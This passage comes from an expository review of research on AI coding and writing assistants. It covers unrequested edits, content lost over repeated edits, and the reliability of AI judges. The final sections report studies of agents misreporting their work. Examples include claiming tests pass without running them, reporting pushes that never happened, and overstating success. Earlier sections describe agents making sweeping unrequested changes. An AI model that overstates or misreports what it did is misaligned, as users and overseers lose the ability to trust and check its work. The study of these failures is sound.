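A programmer might welcome some of this extra code, and a repair can differ from the smallest one and still be reasonable. In a blinded audit of 100 passing repairs with high excess, one annotator judged that 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were valid alternative fixes and 4 were unclear. Excluding the unclear cases, 82.3% contained unnecessary edits (95% confidence interval 73.5% to 88.6%). A high score therefore usually indicates over-editing, but about one in six high scores penalizes a legitimate alternative.

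An edit counts as "unnecessary" if the repair did not need it, but it could still be useful, as a check for missing values would be if it prevented a crash later. The request, "Fix and complete my function," may also have encouraged additions, since a model could fairly read "complete" as an invitation to add code. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) adds that the size of a patch (a set of changes to code) does not measure the effort of reviewing it, because a longer, more explicit version can be easier to understand than a short, complex one. But the developers who compared pairs of repairs nearly always found the one with less unnecessary change easier to review, so size seems to be a good guide to review effort for short functions.

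In *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, Chai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also plant bugs in working programs, but they measure precision, the share of a model's edited lines that the repair needed. If one line needs fixing and the model changes it along with four others, precision is 20%. On programs with bugs that span several lines, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 77.8% and GPT-5.5 60.9%, even though all the models were told to make minimal edits. The models ranked in the same order in Zhu and colleagues' work, but here GPT-5.5 passed the tests more often (84.3% against 75.8%). A team that also has to review the changes would therefore pick a different model from a team that cares only about passing tests.

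Chai and colleagues inspected patches that passed but had low precision and found that 1.9% of them fixed bugs in the reference solutions. Going beyond the request therefore had a small benefit.

### Edits across whole projects

Unrequested changes are easy to measure in short functions with planted faults, but agents mostly work on whole projects, where the smallest repair is unknown. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) avoid this problem by dividing a successful patch into blocks of changed lines, undoing one block at a time and rerunning the tests. They count a block as unneeded if the tests still pass without it.

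They applied this to 7,660 patches by 18 models running in GitHub's command-line agent. Most of these models were newer than those above. Most of the patches came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real Python tasks. On these tasks, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer had. This ratio exaggerates the over-editing, because 61% of the extra edits were tests, 13% were documentation and only 21% were code. On average, 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with about 14% in the developers' patches for the same tasks.

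Many reviewers would welcome the added tests even if they hadn't asked for them. When Goel and colleagues planted new bugs in the repaired code, the added tests caught 68.1% of the bugs, while the existing tests in the same files caught 45.6%.

The comparison between agents and developers depends on which blocks count as needed. Tests don't exercise everything a program should do, so some blocks that appear unneeded actually matter. A stricter check also counts a block as needed if it changes behavior in the way the developer's patch did. Under that check, agents are no longer ahead of developers but 4.5 percentage points behind. However, using the developer's patch as the standard favors developers, so the safest reading is that the two are close.

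Of the remaining unneeded blocks that Goel and colleagues could probe, 89% changed what the program did, for example by hiding an error that it would otherwise have reported. The agents wrote 83% of them while making the fix itself, and hardly any were left over from debugging, so a tool for deleting scratch files and debug messages would miss nearly all of them. On DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks that mostly involve building features, about 20% of agents' code blocks were unneeded, again close to the developers' figure.

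An earlier study also found that agents refactored code, meaning they restructured it without changing what it does, less often than people. *Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,691 agent-written patches for Java issues, none of which mainly asked for refactoring. Agents refactored in 21.43% of their patches, and human developers in 36.72% of theirs. In about one patch in ten, the agent refactored where the human fix had not. The agents' patches came from older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

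Averages like these can obscure rare, extreme cases. Tian and colleagues describe a real project in which an agent working on an issue to remove three lines of unused code changed 16,881 lines across 89 files. Patches that included refactoring were also less likely to compile, even after accounting for patch size and task difficulty.

Models over-edit isolated functions much more visibly than whole projects. Newer models may over-edit less, which would fit the falling share of overreach in the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied. The editing method could also matter. In the experiment with planted faults, the models wrote out a complete function, so rewriting it took little more work than repairing it. Agents in a project typically replace selected passages. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

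### Asking the model to keep the original

The easiest remedy is to ask the model to preserve existing code. Zhu and colleagues repeated their experiment with "but keep as much of the original code as possible" added to the end of the request. Across 50 model settings, the mean excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131. In a 100-token function like the one in the worked example, that means about 15 unneeded tokens inserted instead of 25. Added complexity fell by 26.6%, and the pass rate rose by 2.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.1).

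The clause reduced excess editing in all 50 settings, with the largest reductions for the models that over-edited most. But the models still differed so much that GPT-5.5 High with the clause exceeded the smallest repair by twice as much as Claude Opus 4.7 High did without it.

The restriction made the repairs more successful, probably because every rewritten line is another chance to break something. Chai and colleagues found that in 39.2% of failed repairs that contained some correct edits, the model had fixed all the planted bugs but introduced a new error.

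Stricter wording can reduce the excess further. With Qwen3-14B, a small open model, the ordinary request gave a mean excess of 0.123 and the "keep" clause 0.074. Asking for the smallest possible patch reduced it to 0.035, with a slightly higher pass rate. A limit of three edited lines gave 0.024 but lost most of the gain in pass rate. A fixed limit would also block changes that require edits in many places, such as renaming a function.

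Chai and colleagues found the same effect when they removed the request for minimal edits from their standard instructions. Precision dropped for every model they compared, including by 40 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Letting models retry, or showing them the failed tests, raised the pass rate but did not improve precision. The feedback shows only whether the code works, not how much of it was necessary.

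The evidence is less encouraging for whole projects. Goel and colleagues cite work by Luo and colleagues (2026), who found that instructions to keep changes minimal barely helped. If most of the extra lines are tests and documentation, users who don't want them may get better results by asking the assistant to leave them out than by asking for a small patch.

### Training models to make smaller edits

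A clause works only if the user remembers to write it. Zhu and colleagues therefore tried to make restraint a habit by training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 4,141 programs with planted faults. They compared four methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the smallest repair.
- Rejection-sampled fine-tuning has the model attempt each repair eight times, and trains it on the three smallest attempts that pass.
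- Preference training shows it pairs of its own passing repairs and trains it to favor the smallest over the largest.
- Reinforcement learning lets it try repairs, scores each one and makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

For a repair that passes the tests, the score in reinforcement learning is

r(M) = 0.1 − E(M)

A failed repair scores −0.2. The smallest repair has no excess and scores 0.1. The repair in the worked example, with its 40 extra tokens, scores 0.1 − 0.283 = −0.183, barely better than a failed one. Once the excess passes 0.3, a working repair scores lower than a failed one. By this formula, GPT-5.5 High's passing repairs would have averaged −0.199 with the ordinary request. Ranking working code below broken code would be wrong for a product, where working code is usually worth more, but as a training signal it strongly discourages rewriting.

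The table shows how each method did on the kinds of fault used in training and on 20 new kinds. The last column gives the change in score on LiveCodeBench, a general programming test on which the original model scored 32.6%.

| Method | Passed, familiar faults | Passed, new faults | Mean excess, new faults | Change in general coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 points |
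| Rejection-sampled fine-tuning | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 points |
| Preference training | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 points |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 points |

Supervised fine-tuning did very well on familiar faults, but the model had learned to reverse particular kinds of damage and failed more than half the time on new kinds. Its figure for excess changes was slightly negative because some repairs changed fewer tokens than the reference repair, but that figure covers only successful repairs. Preference training and reinforcement learning passed about equally often, but reinforcement learning produced roughly half as many excess changes and did not reduce general coding ability.

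This result depended on the penalty for size. When Zhu and colleagues rewarded the model only for passing tests, its mean excess on new faults was 0.189, nearly four times as high as with the penalty, and it passed tests less often.

The effect also carried over to Java. On real bugs confined to one function, the trained model's excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060, while its pass rate barely changed, from 7.4% to 7.0%. The low pass rates limit what this result can show, because the comparison rests on the few bugs that a small model could fix. A 14-billion-parameter version showed a similar but smaller improvement. Nobody in these experiments trained a frontier model this way or tested the result on changes that span several files.

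### Removing the excess afterward

Another approach is to let the agent finish and then trim its patch. Goel and colleagues tested two ways to do this on SWE-bench Verified. When they asked the agent to audit its own changes, it found 35.5% of the unneeded code, and 65.7% of what it flagged was unneeded. The second method, automatic pruning, undid each block of changes and left it out if the visible tests still passed. This found 67.3% of the unneeded code, but more than half of what it removed was needed. After pruning, 89% of the patches still solved the task.

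Pruning breaks one working patch in nine, which is too many to lose for the sake of tidiness, so it seems better suited to suggesting deletions than to making them. The self-audit is safer but misses nearly two thirds of the unrequested changes. Tian and colleagues built a tool that removes or repairs only doubtful refactoring, and it raised the average share of patches that compiled from 19.34% to 38.33%. Because so few patches compiled without the tool, it is hard to know how much it would help a current agent.

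### Over-editing in prose

A paragraph has no tests to pass, so researchers compare a model's changes with those of human editors. The closest equivalent to a planted fault is minimal-edit grammar correction, where the model should fix errors in grammar, spelling and punctuation and leave the phrasing alone. Precision (P) is then the share of the model's changes that match the human corrections, and recall (R) is the share of the human corrections that the model made. The usual combined score is

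F₀.₅ = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R)

Benchmarks for grammatical error correction give precision more weight than recall because they treat a wrong correction as worse than a missed error (*Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction*, 2025).

Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, tested seven models on essays by learners of English. Asked simply to correct errors, the models found many of them but also rewrote correct sentences. An instruction to make minimal edits and not paraphrase raised the precision of Qwen3-8B, for example, from 45.3% to 56.4%, but lowered its recall from 46.9% to 27.6%. Across the seven models, recall fell by 6 to 22 points. Asking models to preserve the original did not hurt results on average in code, but in prose it made them miss real errors, perhaps because it is much harder to tell a mistake from a clumsy phrase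 than a passing test from a failing one.

Listing 25 permitted types of correction improved the results of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not those of the other models. The models also edited less when they received many sentences at once. Gemini 3.1 Pro left 33.8% of sentences unchanged when given one at a time and 50.5% when given 120 together. Karpo and Chernodub guess that larger batches leave the model with less attention available for stylistic changes, but they did not test this. For the strongest models, batches of about 15 sentences gave the best balance.

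In *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) have a model correct the same sentence eight times and keep only the edits that recur. In the services contract, an assistant would probably correct "reciept" every time but reword clause 9 differently on each attempt, so voting would keep the spelling correction and drop the rewording. On web text with few errors, voting raised the precision of Llama 3.1 8B from 19.8% to 37.9%, while recall fell from 61.5% to 33.1%. Voting can't remove a change that the model makes the same way every time, and the model has to generate eight times as much text.

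#### Changes to meaning and voice

Grammar scores count edits but don't measure their effect on the author's argument. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three smaller models 86 student essays on self-driving cars, along with an expert's feedback on each, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own. In one case, they asked Claude Haiku to correct only the grammar of an essay that concluded America was perhaps not ready, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". The model deleted "perhaps" and reversed the comparison, writing "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". The new sentence is grammatical, so someone skimming for typos could easily approve it.

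Even when asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and used 40% to 87% more adjectives. The expert's feedback, which covered content as well as grammar, may have led to some of the changes. But the students had the same feedback and changed far less, and the shift in emotional language was larger when the models received no feedback.

In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro improve 300 personal stories. The models used fewer contractions and first-person pronouns, longer words and many more commas. For instance, GPT-5.4 changed "We'd been friends since year 9" to "We had been friends since Year 9". A request to improve a story invites changes, so these were not all unrequested. A prompt that also asked the models to preserve the author's voice is a better test. It reduced the average size of the stylistic changes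 by 32%, but most of them still went in the same direction. First-person pronouns and common function words were especially hard to protect.

Van Nuenen concludes that the rewriting mostly affected style, because a program that scores similarity of meaning rated the originals and rewrites at 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts. Abdulhai and colleagues used closely related software and concluded that meaning had shifted substantially. The two results are compatible because van Nuenen's baseline was unrelated texts, while theirs was the much smaller changes that writers made themselves. Neither score is a safe check on an individual document, since swapping "benefits" and "drawbacks" can reverse a conclusion and leave nearly all the words in place. Both projects also looked at a single round of editing, and content can disappear gradually over many rounds.

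The same three models appear in the experiment with planted faults, where their order is almost reversed. GPT-5.4 over-edited code far more than Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, yet it changed the style of the stories least, with an average effect less than half the size of theirs. The tasks were different, and three models are too few to establish a pattern. Still, a model that makes few unrequested changes to code may make more in a contract, so it is worth testing separately before it edits one.

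## Testing whether content survives repeated edits

An assistant may edit the same contract many times before anyone signs it, and each edit starts from whatever the previous one left. Measuring the damage would normally require someone to prepare a correct version of the document by hand for every edit. In April 2026, Laban and colleagues at Microsoft Research avoided this with DELEGATE-52, a collection of round-trip tests. In each test, a model makes a reversible edit and then undoes it in a separate session. If the model made no mistakes, the result should match the original document, so the original can be used to check it.

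### How a round trip works

One of the documents is an accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organization. The model is first asked to split the ledger into separate files by expense category. In a new session, with no record of the first, it is asked to merge those files into one in chronological order. If the model drops a payment or miscopies an amount in either session, the merged ledger will almost certainly differ from the original.

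Let s be the original, and let M(d, x) be what a model produces from document d and instruction x. The returned version is then

ŝ = M(M(s, split), merge)

The score, sim(s, ŝ), is 100% if the two versions have the same content.

Laban and colleagues wrote a separate scoring program for each field because a character-by-character comparison would penalize harmless differences. The recipe program extracts the ingredients (40% of the score), steps (40%) and tips (20%). The score stays the same if the model turns 200 g of butter into 0.2 kg or reorders the ingredients, but it falls sharply if 200 g becomes 800 g. The researchers also checked that scores fall at least in proportion to missing content, so a document that has lost K of its N parts may score at most 1 − K/N.

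DELEGATE-52 covers 52 fields, from Python code and crystallography to subtitles and textile patterns. Each of its 310 test environments contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, several pairs of edits, and distractor files that are related but not needed for any edit. Laban and colleagues ran 19 models through ten round trips in a row, or 20 interactions. Most environments had fewer than ten pairs of edits, so some pairs were repeated. In the main experiment, the models had no tools and wrote out the changed files in full.

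A model could get a perfect score by returning every document unchanged. To check for this, the researchers had GPT-5.4 classify 12,409 individual edits. It judged that the models had carried out the instruction at least partly in 93.8% of them, and only partly in 16.7%. Partial edits, such as a half-finished split, are easier to reverse, so the scores probably overstate the models' performance slightly.

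The score also can't show which of the two sessions went wrong, or whether the split was any good. The test doesn't work for edits with no single correct reversal, such as improving the style of a letter.

### What was left after 20 interactions

The table gives the average score for six of the 19 models. The last column is the share of runs in which at least one round trip lowered the score by ten points or more.

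| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a large failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 61.3% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

The best three models lost about 25% on average, and the average loss across all 19 was about 50%. Each scoring program weights content by its importance in that field, so a 25% loss doesn't mean that a quarter of the words were wrong.

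Python was the exception, with 17 of the 19 models still scoring at least 98% after 20 interactions, the threshold at which Laban and colleagues call a model ready for delegated work in a field. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro met this threshold in only 11 of the 52 fields. The researchers link the Python result to earlier findings that models do best where software can check their answers during training. In a separate analysis of single round trips, GPT-5.2 also preserved repetitive, highly structured documents somewhat better than ordinary prose. A services contract is closer to prose, so good experiences with code are a poor guide to how well a model will preserve one.

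### Why a short test misleads

Someone who tried GPT-5.4 on a single round trip would find that it kept 94.3% of the content, which sounds tolerable. If every later round trip kept the same share of what remained, ten of them would leave

0.943¹⁰ ≈ 56%

The observed figure was 71.5%. The single score therefore greatly overstates the model's safety over a long job, but extrapolating from that score is too pessimistic because the losses slowed as the test went on. GPT-5.4 lost 5.7 points in the first round trip and only 0.6 in the tenth.

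Differences between documents probably explain part of the slowdown. Suppose half the documents lose nothing and the other half lose 11.4% per round trip. The average after one round trip is again 94.3%, but after ten it is about 65%, because the documents that are easy to preserve stay intact and hold the average up. (This split is invented.)

GPT-5.4 kept about 87% of the content when it repeated a single pair of edits ten times, compared with 66.9% when the edits varied. A model seems to settle into a stable cycle when it repeats a task, and to make new mistakes with each new kind of edit. Laban and colleagues suspect that their main results would have been worse if every environment had contained ten different pairs of edits. The decline also continued past 20 interactions. In a longer run, GPT-5.4 was down to 58.7% after 100.

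Models with similar scores at first can also diverge over repeated edits. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were within half a point of each other after one round trip and almost 16 points apart after ten. A short test is still somewhat useful for choosing a model, because the same five models had the highest scores after 2 interactions and after 20.

Errors compound more in some kinds of text than in others. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) had models paraphrase their own output up to five times and measured how much more certain the text sounded than the source. In medical texts, the overstatement grew with each pass. On another dataset, most of the overstatement appeared in the first pass, and it changed little afterward.

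### A few large failures

Most documents declined abruptly, even though the averages fell gradually. A model would return a document almost intact for several rounds and then lose 10 to 30 points or more in one. Drops of at least ten points in a single round trip accounted for 81% of GPT-5.4's total loss, and an even larger share for most of the other models.

Small errors were no rarer in strong models than in weak ones. They added up to about six points per run for GPT-5.4 and four for GPT-4o, though GPT-4o's documents soon had little intact content left to lose. Large failures, however, came later and less often in the stronger models. Just over half the runs with the best three models had no large failures, so few documents lost close to 25%. A user is more likely to get back a document that is either in fairly good condition or seriously damaged.

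Rare, large failures are easy to miss in a small trial. GPT-5.4 had a large failure in 13.9% of its first round trips. If every document carried that risk, someone who tried three would see no large failure about 64% of the time (0.861³) and might reasonably conclude that the assistant was safe. They would need to try 20 documents to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one large failure.

### Corruption and deletion

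A document can lose content because the model leaves something out, or because it keeps the item and gets it wrong. Laban and colleagues separate the two by counting items such as ledger entries or ingredients. If the original has n items and the returned version has n′,

coverage = min(n′/n, 1)
deletion = 1 − coverage
corruption = coverage − score

Suppose a ledger with 100 entries comes back with 95 and scores 75%. Coverage is 95%, so deletion accounts for 5 points of the loss and corruption for the other 20.

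By this measure, deletion caused 70% to 73% of the loss in weak models such as GPT-4o, but only 22% to 27% in Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, counting can miss deletions. If a model drops five payments and invents five others, the total stays the same and the whole loss counts as corruption. The researchers also labeled individual failures by type. The models differed much less in that analysis, with deletion making up 28% to 43%. Corruption was the larger part for every model, so it exceeded deletion in the strongest models by both methods.

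Simple checks catch deletions much more easily than changed figures. A count of the entries, or even the file size, can reveal a missing payment. A changed amount, such as the false liability cap in the services contract, leaves the count the same and the length almost the same, so someone has to compare each figure with the original to find it.

Good prose can make the problem worse. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people read either original texts or versions that AI had rewritten 100 times. They found the rewritten versions more polished and credible, although the factual information had deteriorated.

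### Longer documents, extra files and tools

Laban and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 without distractors on documents of different sizes in five fields. After 20 interactions, the score was 91.4% for documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% for those of about 10,000. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by roughly 0.7 points after one round trip but 3.6 after ten, so a short test also underestimates the effect of length.

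The distractors had a similar delayed effect. Removing them improved GPT-5.4's score by only 0.4 points after one round trip but by 6.3 after ten. A user can easily act on this by giving the assistant only the files the edit needs.

Tools make targeted replacement possible, but the four models that the researchers tested with tools scored about six points lower on average than they did without them. GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. The models could read, write and delete files and run Python programs, but had no dedicated search-and-replace tool.

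In a Hacker News discussion of the paper, the programmer Simon Willison objected that reading and writing whole files is "just round-tripping with an extra step". But the models also had a Python tool, which they could have used to make targeted replacements, and GPT-5.4 used code alone for 45% of its edits. In another 49%, it wrote the files out by hand, which carries the same copying risk as having no tools. The experiment therefore shows that basic tools don't solve the problem, but it provides little evidence about an editor built for targeted changes. Many of the tasks were also poorly suited to such changes. For example, splitting a ledger by category moves nearly every line and requires the model to judge which category each payment belongs to.

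#### Images

Image models did far worse. The researchers tested nine on six photographs, with edits such as changing foliage to autumn colors and back. None reached 65% after the first round trip, and the best scored about 30% after 20 interactions.

These scores are hard to compare with those for text. They measure similarity of structure, color and pixels, so a harmless change can lower them. Some edits also destroy information. If a model redraws a photograph in the style of Van Gogh, the brushstrokes hide details that even a perfect editor could only guess at when restoring the photograph. The result shows that image models change a great deal that wasn't requested, but it probably exaggerates how much of this is due to model error.

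### AI judges as checkers

Asking a model whether two versions of a document mean the same thing is less work than writing a scoring program for every kind of document. Laban and colleagues compared such judgments with scores from their own programs. On the harder cases, where the two versions were within 20% of each other in length, GPT-5.4's ratings had a correlation of only 0.47 with the programs' scores. Simple measures of overlapping text reached about 0.40 and cost almost nothing to run. AI judges tended to overrate documents that looked similar but contained serious errors.

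The comparison assumes the scoring programs are correct, but they also miss some errors. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, tested judges without such scores. He planted one change of meaning in each of 80 scientific passages, altering how likely, frequent or precise something was. Four AI judges saw each passage with only that change, and with the same altered sentence inside a broader rewrite. They wrongly approved the change 23 to 60 percentage points more often when the surrounding prose was also rewritten.

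Harmless rewording can therefore hide a harmful change from software as well as from people. Giving the judge a short checklist of commitments to verify reduced false approvals by 24 to 76 points. Only three of the comparisons met the study's preset criteria for coverage and controls, though missing answers could not have reversed any effect. Asking a judge about specific figures and conditions is likely to work better than asking whether the text has kept its meaning.

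### Microsoft's clarification

After the paper attracted discussion, Microsoft published a clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test of long editing jobs with little human checking between steps. The benchmark is a diagnostic tool and does not measure overall ability, task success or what users get out of these systems. "Corruption" refers to lost or altered content, regardless of whether the model completed the task or satisfied the user.

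Microsoft adds that the basic tool setup should not be taken to represent products built for particular kinds of work, which can reduce the damage with verification loops (automatic checks that send faulty work back to the model), specialized tools and human oversight. It expects further improvement and says the findings are not evidence that AI lacks practical value. It still reports that strong models lost roughly 19% to 34% over 20 interactions, a range that matches the best five of the 19 models, and that Python files lost less than 1% on average.

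Most of this is fair, and the researchers caution that their tool setup was basic. Few people would make 20 major reorganizations to a ledger without once looking at it, and correcting a typo is much easier for a model. But the test was also easier than real work in some respects, because the documents were short and the instructions were complete. The researchers found that longer documents and longer jobs made the losses worse. A stress test can therefore understate the damage in some jobs and overstate it in others.

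The weakest part is the claim about mitigation, for which Microsoft gives no measurements. Verification loops in particular can do harm. In *When Jev Helps and Hurts* (2026), researchers had a separate component, Jev, decide whether an agent's spreadsheet was acceptable. This raised the success rate of the small model GPT-5.4 mini from 60.00% to 66.43%, but lowered that of the much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol from 87.86% to 81.07%. It also lowered the rate for the other four models tested. In one task, Jev rejected a correct spreadsheet because some cells were blank, as the task required. GPT-6.1 Sol then filled them with the word "Keep", a hallucinated edit caused by the check. These results cover only one checker, but they show that adding a verification loop doesn't guarantee an improvement.

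### Newer models and products

There appear to be no published DELEGATE-52 results for models released after GPT-5.4. Scores rose from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, so newer models may well do better, but other tests suggest that they still damage content.

The nearest equivalent, *AVCodeEdit* (2026), tests agents that edit audio and video by writing code. GPT-6.1 Sol and two other recent models made three successive edits on each of 50 tasks. By the third round, the edits they had already completed were still more than 92% intact, but only 88% to 92% of the source-preservation checks that had passed at first still passed. Users are likely to look for the changes they asked for, so the larger losses were in material they had less reason to inspect. The test had only three rounds and no reversals, so its results cannot be compared with those of DELEGATE-52.

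Wu and Wu (2026), in *The Last Mile Is the File*, tested three products on Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, with one request per task. On 50 easy tasks, OpenAI's Codex, running a model labeled gpt-6-sol, made every requested change correctly, but in eight of the files it also made a hidden worksheet visible. On 50 hard tasks that each involved three linked files, no product met every requirement. This is partly because the scoring was strict. One failed check failed the whole task, and the checks may have rejected some legitimate alternatives. Unrequested changes explain only part of the result, because the products also left requested changes unfinished.

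Some individual errors are more informative than the totals. One product, WorkBuddy, correctly changed a payment deadline to 30 days after acceptance, but dropped the condition that the invoice had to comply with the rules. In another file, it reportedly replaced a formula for an average with its result at the time. The spreadsheet looks right, but the average won't change when someone updates the data. *DocOps* (2026) likewise found that document agents often accept output that looks plausible without checking how it works.

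Editing tools can prevent some errors by rejecting an edit when the match for its target passage is uncertain. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) tested 640 edits, written in several formats, on real Python files. Edits that located the passage by quoting it exactly were never applied in the wrong place without an error message. When the software accepted approximate matches, 2.3% of single edits and 39% of edits with several parts went wrong silently.

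### Running a round-trip test

The following procedure adapts these methods to a user's own documents. It requires some patience, but only a little programming.

1. Choose documents that resemble the real work in length and format, and make copies. Twenty documents give a reasonable chance of exposing a failure that strikes one in seven.
2. Write at least five different pairs of reversible edits, including some that reorganize the whole document. For a contract, one edit could move all the definitions into a schedule at the end and record in a separate file where each came from. Its partner would put them back. Don't mention in the first instruction that a reversal will follow.
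3. List what must survive, such as amounts, dates, names, conditions and formulas, and write a script or checklist that compares each item with the original. Decide in advance which differences are harmless.
4. Test the checker before testing the assistant. It should pass the untouched original and a harmlessly reformatted copy, and fail a copy in which someone has changed the liability cap to $25,000. The researchers behind *RevGuard* (2026), a system for protecting documents during AI editing, confirm that their checks catch a planted fault before they run any model.
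5. Run each edit and its reversal in separate sessions, with the same tools and accompanying files as in normal work. Look at the version in between to make sure that the assistant really made the edit.
6. Continue for ten round trips, feeding each result into the next, and compare every result with the original. Comparing it only with the previous version allows small differences to add up. *ConserveEdit* (2026) demonstrated this with images, which stayed stable over repeated edits when the software checked each one against the source, and drifted when it checked against the latest version.
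7. Record the worst result and the number of large failures as well as the average, and repeat the test when the model or the editing tool changes.

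## Checking the assistant's report of its own work

A round-trip test estimates how often an assistant damages documents of a certain kind, but after a real task the user needs to know whether it damaged a particular document. Many users have little besides the assistant's report to judge by. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared 5,115 final reports from SWE-chat with logs of what the agents had done. In the median session, the agent took 59 actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and made four claims in its report. On average, the reports referred to 9.4% of the actions.

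Users don't want a report that lists all 59 actions, so leaving most of them out is not a fault in itself. But they also can't treat a report that mentions few actions as a sign that the code will need fixing. When developers later had to change or remove the agent's code, the share of actions reported was only about 1.6 percentage points lower than in other sessions.

Agents often announce a plan before they start. A report that matches the plan is weak evidence that the agent did what it reported, though the match may reassure a user. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the log of its actions. They compared only broad types of action, such as reading and writing, so the result doesn't show that any particular claim in a report was false.

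### Four kinds of unfaithful claim

Yang and colleagues studied what agents get wrong in their reports, starting from 1,221 records that Tang and colleagues had labeled as inaccurate self-reports in SWE-chat and code-editor sessions. This category made up 22.58% of the breakdowns in Tang and colleagues' study. Yang and colleagues kept the SWE-chat cases in which a user had challenged a claim about the work and the agent had then admitted or corrected the error. They compared each claim with the agent's records and could classify 339 claims. For another 56, the records were not enough to determine what had happened. A few claims fit more than one category, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100%.

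| Category | Share of claims | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | Claims more than the work achieved | It raised a default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything, but the search page still asked for 100 |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | Misdescribes a measurement, an action or the result of a check | It added four to-do files to an existing six and reported a total of 14 |
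| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | States a cause or rule that the evidence does not establish | It blamed one audio component for a silent recording, though no test had isolated that component from the others |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | Credits real work or results to the wrong source, object or version | It reported that a fix was part of a set of changes that the project had merged an hour before the fix existed |

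Overstated success takes several forms. In 110 claims, the agent declared something complete or correct when a required part was missing or still wrong. In 71, it promised behavior that failed under a condition the task included. In the other 56, it treated an intermediate step, such as a successful build, as proof that the final result worked. (Two of the 235 claims in the category fit two of these descriptions.)

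These shares describe only errors that users noticed and agents admitted. Anyone who runs a broken program can quickly see that it doesn't work, but a wrong explanation of a bug can go unchallenged for months. Overstated success may therefore make up a smaller share of all unfaithful claims than of the ones counted here.

### Real work and a false report

In the case of the missing database tables, the agent falsely reported that it had made sure the tables existed. It had added calls to a routine for creating them, but it reread that routine only after the user objected that the errors were back. The routine split its file of instructions into chunks and discarded each one because it began with a comment, a note meant for human readers. The program therefore called the routine as intended, but the routine created no tables.

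A diff would have confirmed that the agent had added the calls, but not revealed that its claim about the tables was false. Listing the database's tables after a restart would have revealed that in seconds.

In another case, the user wanted an agent to update a pull request, a set of changes proposed to a project. The changes came from a contributor's fork, a separate copy of the repository.

1. The agent merged the changes and ran 225 tests, all of which passed.
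2. It pushed the result, meaning that it uploaded its commits, and reported "Done."
3. The user saw that the pull request still showed conflicts and questioned the report.
4. The agent pushed again under the branch name it expected, but the pull request did not change.
5. It eventually discovered that it had been pushing to the main repository, while the pull request followed a branch in the fork.
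6. It pushed the merge to the fork and confirmed that the pull request now contained it without conflicts.

The tests and the first push succeeded, but neither showed that the changes had reached the pull request. Yang and colleagues describe a similar error in which an agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy, but the check had tested the previous version, which was still running.

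Agents also report on commands they never ran. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe an agent that reported "All tests pass" after searching the text of the test files without running any of them. Another reported pushing its changes when the log contained no push command. A user can catch these claims by checking whether the log contains the command. In the pull request case, that check would have found a successful push, so the user would also have had to notice where it went.

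### How common unfaithful reports are

Yang and colleagues also drew a random sample of SWE-chat sessions and took one report from each, whether or not the user had complained. Of 435 work reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. One researcher annotated the reports and another verified the annotations. They counted a claim as unfaithful only if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established in some identifiable way. They did not count a claim as unfaithful merely because the agent had run no test.

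Their later test of a detector used 2,356 claims from 409 of these reports. The published percentages imply that 484 of those claims, about one in five, were unfaithful. The errors were concentrated in a minority of the reports. Sixty-two reports contained one unfaithful claim, 43 contained two and 57 contained three or more. By subtraction, those 57 reports account for at least 336 of the 484 unfaithful claims, an average of nearly six each. A user who finds one false claim in a report therefore has good reason to check the rest.

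Like other results from SWE-chat, the 37.24% may not apply to other users or products. Claude models wrote 94.9% of the responses in the part of SWE-chat that Tang and colleagues annotated. The 37.24% may also be too low, because the annotators could not resolve some claims and may have overlooked others.

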